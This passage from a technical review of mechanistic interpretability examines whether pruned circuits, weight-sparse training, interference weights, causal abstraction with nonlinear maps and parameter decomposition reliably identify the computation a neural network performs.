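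The original model was right 89 per cent of the time on opposite-gender prompts and 81 per cent of the time on same-gender ones, so it can't have been using the second rule. Drori pruned it 100 times with different random starting points and kept the 77 circuits that reached a loss below 0.15. Many of these circuits gave the correct pronoun a probability near zero on same-gender prompts, which shows that they used the second rule even though the original model didn't.

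Adding same-gender prompts to the pruning data would presumably have prevented this mistake, but researchers would have to think of the competing rule first. The usual scores are also unreliable for picking the best circuit from many runs. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) ran automated methods with 30 random seeds per task and compared circuits of equal size from the same method. The circuit with the better faithfulness score sometimes behaved worse on held-out data.

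Drori also scored circuits by how many of the model's 20 most important nodes they contained, measuring each node's importance by how much removing it alone hurt the model's performance. Every circuit he looked at scored poorly. He doesn't put much weight on this result, because many of the missing nodes had no clear meaning and may only keep activations in their normal range, much like a constant bias.

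### Help from normalisation

Layer normalisation, which accounts for some self-repair, also gives nodes a larger effect in a pruned circuit than in the full model. Suppose ten nodes each add 1 to the residual stream along the direction that favours the right answer, and everything else in the stream has length 30 at right angles to it. The total length is 31.6, so after normalisation the component along the right direction is 10/31.6, or 0.32. If pruning keeps one of the ten nodes and nothing else, the total length is 1 and the normalised component is also 1, about three times what all ten nodes produced in the full model.

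The residual stream in Drori's pruned models was smaller just before the final normalisation. To remove the advantage, he ran the original model on each batch, saved the divisors from its normalisation steps, and used them in the pruned model. In the example, the single node would then contribute only 0.03. With this change, circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss.

Freezing the normalisation didn't reliably make the pruned circuits more faithful. On same-gender prompts, it improved the circuits in the model with a 3,072-dimensional residual stream but made them worse in one with 1,024 dimensions, which surprised Drori. He had tuned the pruning settings once for each model and task, then reused them for all 100 runs, so either result may partly reflect lucky or unlucky settings. He still thinks it is right to freeze the normalisation, but this evidently isn't enough to make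 the circuits faithful.

### Building a network by removing parts

Pruning can exploit more than normalisation. It can also build a working network out of nodes that did something else in the original model. There are more than 10⁵⁷ ways to choose 30 nodes out of 1,000, and the optimiser searches for a choice that does the task. Its objective doesn't reward keeping nodes in their original roles. If removing a node's usual inputs turns it into a useful gender detector, the optimiser will remove them.

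Earlier research had shown that removing weights from an untrained network can make it perform a task better than chance. *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (2019) took networks with random weights and removed some of those weights according to a simple rule based on how training would have changed them. With the remaining weights left untrained, the networks correctly classified 80 per cent of handwritten digits and 24 per cent of the small photographs in the CIFAR-10 dataset. Guessing would get 10 per cent right in both cases.

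Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, searched for the best weights to keep. They gave every weight a score and kept a fixed share of each layer's weights, choosing those with the highest scores. They used gradients to adjust the scores and left the weights at their random values. They found a subnetwork of a large random network that had fewer weights than ResNet-34, a trained image classifier, and matched it on the ImageNet benchmark.

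They explain why such subnetworks should exist with a counting argument. If each subnetwork has a tiny probability q of being good enough, and there are S of them, the chance that none is good enough is roughly

(1 − q)^S

With q at one in a trillion and S at 100 trillion, this is about e⁻¹⁰⁰. Subnetworks overlap, so they are not independent, but S is also far larger in practice, since 1,000 weights already have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ subsets. *Slot Machines* (2021) cites theoretical work with a similar conclusion, that pruning a random network can be as good as training it if the method for choosing what to remove is good enough.

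These subnetworks kept millions of weights, whereas Drori's circuits have at most a few dozen nodes, so the results on random networks show only that the danger exists. The nonsense task is better evidence about small circuits because it uses the same models and pruning method as the real tasks.

### What the critics and defenders said

One commenter on Drori's post thought the random-weight results were just the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a random network contains small subnetworks that train well on their own. Anyone who searches enough randomly shaped pieces of metal will find a usable screw, the commenter wrote, but that doesn't make a screw's shape uninformative about its purpose. The commenter later accepted a correction that the lottery ticket hypothesis involves training the subnetwork after finding it, while the results Drori cited involve no training of the weights.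 The analogy also leaves out the main problem, which is that pruning changes what a node responds to, so a node can take on its role in the circuit only after other parts of the network are removed.

The commenter who suspected cancelling pairs, and who works on parameter decomposition, proposed testing circuits with an adversary like the one in the masking test. The adversary would restore whichever combination of discarded nodes raises the loss most, and a circuit would pass only if it still did the task. The commenter also expected this test to make freezing the normalisation unnecessary.

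Adversarial pruning would probably catch the missing attention pattern. An adversary could restore only some of the query and key nodes and turn the head's attention away from the name, so the circuit would have to include the nodes that prevent this. It's less clear whether adversarial pruning would catch the wrong pronoun rule. On opposite-gender prompts, the model's real mechanism supports the same answer as the wrong rule, so restoring that mechanism may do little harm. The adversarially pruned graphs for "The princess lost" were much larger than the ordinary ones, which suggests that these circuits would grow too.

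Drori limits his conclusion to the pruning algorithm and says his results are weak evidence about whether sparse training is promising. That is fair, but the main evidence that sparse training makes computations simpler is that pruning finds smaller circuits in sparse models. He therefore suggests fixing the algorithm and then checking whether the circuits in sparse models are still smaller. In hindsight, he also thinks mean ablation might have given more faithful circuits than zero ablation, though circuits found with mean ablation needed about 100 nodes just to match a pronoun to a name.

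### The same problems in image classifiers

Replacing removed nodes with their average values (mean ablation) does not remove the problem, at least in image classifiers. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) pruned vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, to find the circuit that decides whether an image belongs to a given class. As a control, Zhang also searched for circuits that assign one class's label to images of an unrelated class. Trained on these false labels, the circuits reached 92.9 per cent accuracy on new images, using 19 per cent of the model's nodes. With randomly assigned labels, accuracy was 52.5 per cent, close to chance. Pruning had again produced a rule that the model doesn't follow, this time in a dense model.

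Normalisation mattered here too. Freezing it at the full model's values lowered the accuracy of circuits trained on the true labels by up to 22.6 percentage points.

Zhang therefore changed the method in two ways. The circuits had to reproduce the model's own decisions, including its mistakes, instead of the correct labels. Each normalisation step also divided by the full model's value or the circuit's own, whichever was larger, so that removing nodes could not amplify the remaining nodes. These changes address the nonsense rules and the help from normalisation, but not the case where two rules agree on all the images used for pruning, because the model's decisions then fit both.

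With these precautions, Zhang tested whether deleting most of an ordinary model's weights after training makes it simpler. Deleting 70 or 90 per cent of them and then fine-tuning the model made the weights more modular, meaning that they split more cleanly into groups with few connections between them. But a class's circuit contained 15.0 per cent of the nodes in the original model and between 15.6 and 15.9 per cent in the sparser ones. The sparser models' circuits had fewer weights only because the models did. Without the limit on normalisation, the estimated circuits were smaller in the sparser models, though with wide uncertainty. Zhang suggests that a network may have to be sparse during training for its computation to become simpler.

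A further experiment supports the repaired method. Zhang deleted 70 per cent of the weights without fine-tuning, which harmed some classes badly, and then restored only the deleted weights that lay inside one class's original circuit. Summed over 100 classes, this reversed 93 per cent of the drop in the log-probability of the right class. Restoring the same number of weights from other classes' circuits or from random sets of nodes reversed at most 42 per cent. For the American alligator, accuracy had fallen from 92 to 48 per cent, and restoring the circuit's weights brought it back to 92. The circuits therefore contain weights that the model depends on for the class, although those weights could play a different role when the rest of the model is missing.

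### One weight at a time

Sparse training can also be tested without pruned circuits. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) removed one weight at a time from an otherwise intact model and checked which inputs this affected. This tests local degeneracy for the simplest parameter directions, the individual weights. The test covers the model's whole training distribution, so it doesn't require choosing a task first.

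For each weight, they found the places in a text where setting it to zero changed the model's predictions most. A language model then wrote up to 100 short Python functions that tried to describe these places, for instance "the current word is *import* or *from*". To score a function, the researchers removed the weight everywhere except where the function was true, and measured what share of the lost performance this recovered. They also did the reverse, keeping the weight only where the function was false. Suppose removing the weight everywhere raises the loss by 0.0010. If keeping it at the predicted places leaves a rise of 0.0001, the recovery is 0.9. If keeping it everywhere else leaves a rise of 0.0008, the inverse score is 0.2. The final score is

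min(recovery, 1 − inverse)

which is 0.8 here. A weight passes if its best function scores at least 0.75 and is true at no more than half the positions in the text. The second condition excludes descriptions that succeed by covering nearly everything.

With 100 attempts per weight, some descriptions will fit by luck, so the researchers tested the chosen ones on new text. They sampled nonzero weights from the feed-forward layers of four models:

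| Model | Weights passing on one new sample | Passing reliably over ten |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a dense model | 5.0% | 0.4% |

*The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, an abstract for a workshop at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, reports rates of 17 to 35 per cent for sparse models and 5 to 9 per cent for dense ones. These match the results of the less demanding test. The stricter test lowers all the rates but widens the relative gap between sparse and dense models. The ranking also stayed the same when other language models wrote the descriptions, although the rates changed by up to 30 percentage points.

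This is better evidence for sparse training than the size of pruned circuits, because each ablation changes one weight and leaves the others in place. But even in the best model, 85 per cent of the nonzero weights failed the strict test. Some may fail only because a short function of nearby tokens can't express what they respond to. One weight in the string-closing circuit scored −0.98 when the functions could use only the current token, and 0.83 when they could also use tokens up to eight positions back, since you can't tell from a quotation mark alone whether it opens or closes a string.

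The descriptions also cover only when a weight matters, not what it computes, as Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim acknowledge. Because they remove weights one at a time, a weight with a perfect backup would not appear to matter anywhere.

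## Whether the evidence picks out one computation

Suppose a set of parameter components passes every test described so far. They add up to the network's weights, only a few of them matter on each input, and no combination of the others changes the output. The others might still matter on untested inputs, and a quite different set of components might pass the same tests.

### A connection the training text never needs

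Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, examined a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They rewrote it as a set of direct connections between items easier to interpret than neurons: input tokens and positions, output scores, and 4,096 features from a transcoder that imitates the feed-forward layer. Each connection has a virtual weight, calculated by multiplying the matrices between its two ends. There are about 331 million virtual weights, more than 100 times the number of parameters. The rewritten model gives exactly the same outputs as the original when a correction for the transcoder's errors is included.

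Training can't set the virtual weights independently. The vocabulary has 4,096 tokens, so there are nearly 17 million direct connections from tokens to scores. All of them pass through a residual stream of only 256 dimensions, and the matrices on either side contain about 2 million numbers. Tokens therefore have to share dimensions, and forming a connection that the model needs can also create others. Interference weights are connections that arise in this way and are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

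The largest direct virtual weight from "IN", for example, raises the score of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training set. "E" does follow "IN" there, in capitalized paper titles with words like ACETYLCHOLINE.

Turner and colleagues used two measures to find such weights. A weight's effectiveness estimates how much the model's output would change without it:

effectiveness = ½ E[Var_p(a)]

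Here a lists how much the weight adds to each token's score, Var_p(a) is the variance of these numbers under the model's own probabilities p, and E averages over the data. This is the Fisher approximation to the KL divergence. If a weight w affects only the score of token j, it becomes

½ w² E[s² p_j(1 − p_j)]

where s is the activity at the connection's source. A large weight can therefore have almost no effect. With s = 1, a weight of 2 leading to a token with a probability of 0.0001 has an effectiveness of 0.0002. A weight of 1 leading to a token with a probability of 0.3 has an effectiveness of 0.105, over 500 times as much.

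Helpfulness is the average rise in the loss when one removes the weight. For a weight that affects only the score of token j, it is

helpfulness = E[log(1 − p_j(1 − e^(−sw))) + sw·1(j = t)]

where t is the token that actually comes next, and 1(j = t) is 1 if j is that token and 0 otherwise. Since "utions" never follows "IN", the second term is always zero for this connection. The first term is negative for any positive weight, so removing the connection can only lower the loss. It does little damage, because other parts of the model keep the probability of "utions" low. Its effectiveness is about a thousandth of that of the most effective weights from "IN".

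Removing the least effective 70 per cent of all virtual weights raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, the unit of cross-entropy with natural logarithms. Removing 85 per cent raised it by about 0.07. But nobody could read the model that remained. In a random sample of 7,765 virtual weights, 47.6 per cent were helpful on average, and tens of per cent were clearly helpful, which means a very small model has tens of millions of helpful connections. About 2.4 per cent of the weights supply 90 per cent of the benefit, but even 2 per cent of the virtual weights would be twice as many numbers as the original parameters. Turner and colleagues suspect that the problem lies in using tokens and features as units, since the same model can be dense in one set of coordinates and sparse in another.

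The rewritten model also contains something like the cancelling pair from the discussion of ablation. One feature responds to newlines in computer code, but its largest positive direct connections carry a signal about position in the text. Attention adds a second position signal that nearly cancels the first, so their sum is roughly constant. Someone who read only the largest weights would wrongly conclude that the feature tracks position.

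It is debatable whether the connection from "IN" to "utions" belongs to the model's computation. An account of how the model predicts text like its training data can leave the connection out, and the model would predict the right answers slightly better without it. But the connection could matter on other inputs. Suppose a prompt repeats the made-up word "INutions" until attention raises the probability of "utions" after "IN" to 0.5. A weight of 2 would then have an effectiveness of 0.5, which is 2,500 times its effectiveness at a probability of 0.0001. Nobody has reported this experiment, but the formula implies that a weight's effectiveness depends on the text.

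It seems reasonable to say that the connection is part of the function the network computes, but not part of what training selected it to do. Anyone who wants to know how the model handles deliberately strange prompts needs an account of the function it computes. Researchers could instead define interference as the difference between the model's weights and those of a larger, sparse model that it approximates. They can make that comparison in a toy network trained to imitate a known sparse model, but for a language model they don't have the sparse model, and there may not be one.

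An idle connection is also different from a degenerate direction. A virtual weight is a product of matrices, so no single edit to the original parameters corresponds to removing it. The parameters that produce the connection to "utions" also produce connections the model needs, so changing them would disrupt those connections too. Turner and colleagues expect similar interference between the components that parameter decomposition finds.

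### Eighty-five circuits for one function

Even if everyone agreed which inputs count, several explanations might fit the network's behaviour on them. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough for them to list every candidate explanation. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two binary inputs is 1.

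They first tested each circuit in the network by deleting all the neurons and connections outside it. Eighty-five circuits still computed XOR without error. They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, and found an average of 536 consistent interpretations per circuit.

For example, suppose a neuron has binary inputs A and B and its activation is A + B, which is 0, 1, 1 and 2 on the four possible inputs. If we call any activation above 0.5 "true", the neuron computes A OR B. If we call only activations above 1.5 "true", it computes A AND B. Both descriptions of the neuron are correct, and either can be part of an explanation as long as the labels of later neurons are consistent with it.

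Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for neurons whose activations match its intermediate steps, even after swapping in values from another input. Many algorithms compute XOR, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". They tested just two candidates and found 159 perfect matches in the same network, including some for each.

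Larger networks had more explanations based on circuits. The median was 38 with two neurons per hidden layer and 910,000 with five. No network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic functions at once reduced the number, but the effect levelled off after four functions. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

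These counts exaggerate the disagreement. A circuit with one unnecessary neuron counts separately from the same circuit without it, and the ambiguity of A + B disappears if we describe the neuron as computing a sum. The circuits also passed only one test, which removes the rest of the network. Requiring every combination of the discarded parts to be harmless would presumably rule out many circuits, though two parts that back each other up would still leave two explanations. Méloux and colleagues doubt that choosing the smallest circuit would resolve the ambiguity, since it would mean dismissing an entirely different explanation just because it needs one more node.

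Their networks are tiny, but similar problems occur in pretrained language models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) varied the input statistics while keeping the task the same, using Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. The search algorithm returned circuits that differed in structure but were functionally interchangeable, which the paper calls phantom specialisation. This matters for any argument from local degeneracy, because a researcher who finds different circuits for two kinds of input may conclude that the model has two mechanisms. The search may have picked different members of a set of equivalent circuits.

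*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), however, varied seven defensible analysis choices and found that the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable. This need not conflict with the previous finding, since that study changed the inputs rather than the analysis. Some evidence suggests that the problem also depends on the example. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in three families of language models. Alternative explanations were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

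### Mapping any algorithm onto any network

The search for an algorithm's steps becomes much easier if one may first transform the activations. Researchers often do this because networks spread information over many neurons. In a typical test, they:

1. Apply an invertible map φ to a layer's activations, and assign part of the result to one of the algorithm's variables.
2. Replace that part with its value from another input.
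3. Undo the map and run the rest of the network.
4. Check whether the output is what the algorithm would give if the same variable had changed.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of cases that match. Most researchers allow only linear maps, such as rotations, but the theory of causal abstraction doesn't require them to be linear.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that the test is trivial if φ is unrestricted. Every algorithm for a task then matches every network that solves the task, provided four other conditions hold. The set of possible inputs must be countable, different inputs must produce different activations in every layer, and every layer must have some activations that lead to each output. The network must also be large enough to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order.

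An unrestricted map can act as a lookup table. Each input produces distinct activations, so the map can identify the input from them and store the value the algorithm's variable should have. After the swap, it can send the result to activations that make the later layers produce the required output. The network then appears to follow the algorithm, although the map has performed the computation.

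Sutter and colleagues showed that one can learn such maps in practice. In their first task, a network had to judge whether two pairs of objects were either both matching or both mismatched. In a trained three-layer network, linear maps became much less accurate at the third layer, which would normally suggest that the relevant variables are easier to find in earlier layers. Nonlinear maps were nearly perfect at every layer, and they reached over 80 per cent accuracy even on a network with random weights. For one algorithm, which starts by copying the first object, accuracy stayed near 50 per cent with every kind of map, probably because the nonlinear maps weren't powerful enough.

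The second task was the name task from the discussion of self-repair, tested on Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the two larger models learned it, yet nonlinear maps perfectly matched an algorithm for the task to untrained models of every size. For the largest model, an eight-layer map was almost perfect throughout training, though the model only began to learn the task at around step 3,000. Linear maps improved roughly in step with the model but sometimes scored higher than it did, so they may also have learned part of the task.

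In a further experiment, accuracy was low when the test used names that hadn't appeared in the map's training data, which shows that a good match need not be an explanation. Sutter and colleagues conclude that generalisation should be central to such analyses. They are inclined to think the results for linear maps favour the hypothesis that the models encode information linearly, but admit that they can't justify this formally.

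In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) replied that the theorem revives an old philosophical argument by Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, on a loose enough definition of implementation, nearly any physical system implements nearly any computation. Geiger and colleagues accept a permissive definition, but deny that every implementation is explanatory.

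Their example uses the task with two pairs, such as two shapes and two faces. One system works out whether the shapes match and whether the faces match, then compares the answers. Another works out the final answer from all four objects in one step, and separately records whether the shapes match, but never uses this record. The record and the final answer together determine whether the faces match, so one can relabel the second system's variables to behave exactly like the first's. But setting the relabelled variable "the shapes match" to false requires changing the record and replacing the rule that computes the final answer.

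Ordinary ablation distinguishes these systems, because erasing the record of whether the shapes match disrupts the first but not the second. The ambiguity appears only if one allows interventions on relabelled variables, which is a good reason to prefer tests on parts the network actually has. However, neurons are often the wrong parts to test. In earlier work, Geiger and others found no suitable sets of neurons in a network trained for this task, but rotating the activations was enough to reveal the expected steps.

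Geiger and colleagues would choose between accounts by how well each predicts new cases. If a child really compares two judgements of sameness, and can tell an up arrow from a down arrow, the child should also succeed when arrows replace the faces. They cite experiments in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how language models would perform on variants of a task. For example, one task asks whether a price lies between two others, and a variant gives the price in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira.

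The theorem doesn't apply directly to parameter decomposition, because the components have to add up to the network's weights and an ablation only scales them. But the method also trains a large transformer to select which components to keep on each input, and that transformer could do some of the computation itself, as the lookup-table decomposition did. Adversarial masks make this harder, but they don't make the decomposition unique, since two training runs on the same language model produced rather different subcomponents.

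### What counts as simple

If several accounts pass, the obvious choice is the simplest, but which one is simplest depends on how one measures simplicity. Bushnaq and colleagues want the shortest description, and ask what kind of description it should be. In practice, their methods use rank and frequency as substitutes for length.

Rank can be a poor guide to simplicity. The identity matrix for a layer of 768 numbers has rank 768, the highest possible, although "copy the input" describes it completely. A penalty on rank favours a random rank-one matrix of the same size, even though that matrix takes 1,536 numbers to specify and has no shorter description.

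How often a mechanism is needed depends on the data. If the two mechanisms that VPD could merge into one rank-one piece are each needed on 256 tokens in a batch, separating them lowers the frequency penalty by 11 per cent. If one is needed on 510 tokens and the other on two, separating them lowers the penalty by only 0.4 per cent. The mechanisms and the weights are the same in both cases, but training on the second mixture of texts only slightly favours separating the mechanisms.

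These choices may not matter if every reasonable measure gives much the same answer, but nobody has shown that for language models. Researchers therefore need some view of what makes one description of the network's computation the right one, and their methods imply different views.

### A description that ignores redundancy

One view is that a good description shouldn't change when the weights move along globally degenerate directions. In 2024, Bushnaq and colleagues conjectured that a description free of all such redundancy would need as many numbers as the effective parameter count, which is twice the learning coefficient at the chosen tolerance.

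Removing redundancy can also simplify the connections. If a neuron receives two identical activations with weights of 3 and 2, weights of 5 and 0 give the same result with one fewer connection. Bushnaq and colleagues prove more generally that, for ReLU networks, one can choose coordinates with at least one missing interaction for each free direction that comes from dependent activations or from neurons that switch on and off together.

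The Interaction Basis is their practical version. In each layer, it drops the dimensions that the activations don't occupy and those that don't affect the output. It then chooses axes intended to separate the remaining interactions as far as possible. Invertible linear changes to a layer's coordinates don't change the result, apart from minor ambiguities such as the sign of an axis.

They also argue that redundancy favors networks with separate parts. If two modules don't interact, moving along a free direction in one can't interfere with a free direction in the other, so the network has more freedom in total and a lower learning coefficient. This gives a rough way to judge connections between modules. At a tolerance of 0.0001, a connection of strength 0.01 or less counts as none, and two independent connections of strength 0.1 count as much as one of strength 1. All this holds only if other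 things are equal, and they concede that there might be many more solutions without modules than with them.

*The Local Interaction Basis* (2024) tested a variant in which "local" refers to neighbouring layers. The method isolated the features relevant to the computation in two small networks, one trained on modular addition and the other on CIFAR-10 images, and the resulting interaction graphs helped to interpret the networks. It didn't work well on two language models, GPT-2 Small and a model with about a million parameters trained on simple stories. The interactions were sometimes sparser than with principal component analysis, a standard choice of axes, but still fairly dense, and the features were no easier to interpret.

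One likely reason is superposition. A basis for a layer can't have more directions than the layer has dimensions, so it can have at most two directions for the network that stores five features in two dimensions. The method also removes only what is redundant on all the data.

A deeper difficulty is deciding how much invariance to require. The formulas a + ReLU(b − a) and b + ReLU(a − b) compute the same maximum in different ways. In a network of this shape, the weights can't move continuously from one formula to the other without changing the output on some inputs, so a description that ignores only free directions still distinguishes them. But if we required the same description for every network with the same outputs, we would be describing only the function, not how the network computes it.

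### An account of the actual weights

In 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues instead required their components to add up to the network's weights. They object that transcoders and similar methods replace parts of the network with functions of another form, which makes it hard to relate the explanation to the parameters that do the computing. This makes it hard to edit those parameters precisely, or to predict what the network will do on a different kind of data.

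This position conflicts with the first less than it appears to. Inserting an invertible matrix M and its inverse between two consecutive matrices changes all their rank-one pieces, but each new piece corresponds to an old one, and masking the new pieces in the same way as the old gives the same outputs. This kind of redundancy therefore doesn't affect the ablation test, even though the components are made of particular weights. Some training penalties do depend on the size of the weights, so the optimiser might still find different components.

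Accounting for all the weights also means including those that have no effect on the network's behaviour in training. A piece that reads from a direction the activations never occupy has to go into some component or into the remainder Δ, with an importance of zero on all the data. If a new input activates that direction, the account contains the piece responsible, though the importances learned on the old data may not show that it matters. An account based only on behaviour in training could omit the piece.

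Still, requiring the pieces to add up to the original weights is a weak constraint by itself, because any matrix can be split into rank-one pieces in infinitely many ways. The ablation tests and penalties determine which split is chosen, and they raise the earlier questions about tolerance, data and simplicity again.

### Good enough for a purpose

Others doubt that there has to be a single answer. Méloux and colleagues compare the situation to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations posit different entities but make the same predictions. On a pragmatic view, an explanation is acceptable if it predicts what the network will do and lets people control it. Méloux and colleagues interpret the dispute over activation patching in these terms. Makelov and colleagues objected that a patched direction may misrepresent the mechanism, and Wu and colleagues replied, in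 part, that it still allows prediction and control.

Méloux and colleagues don't insist on this view. For those who want a unique explanation, they suggest stricter criteria, which require the explanation to account for every state of the network and give a causal reason for leaving any part out. They also mention combining several kinds of evidence, as neuroscientists do. But they acknowledge that a unique explanation may be unattainable.

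The pragmatic view is attractive because it replaces an argument about the true computation with tests that people can run. It works well when the competing accounts are interchangeable, as in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, but less well when they give different answers and someone has to act on one of them. For example, *Explanation Multiplicity* considers explanations used in regulatory statements, where a defensible change in the analysis could change the statement's content.

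Whether the evidence picks out one computation also depends on which interventions an account has to predict. Knowing one half of a backup pair may be enough to predict a model's usual completions, but erasing a fact requires knowing both. The nonlinear maps for the name task predicted the effects of swaps almost perfectly, but not after the names changed.
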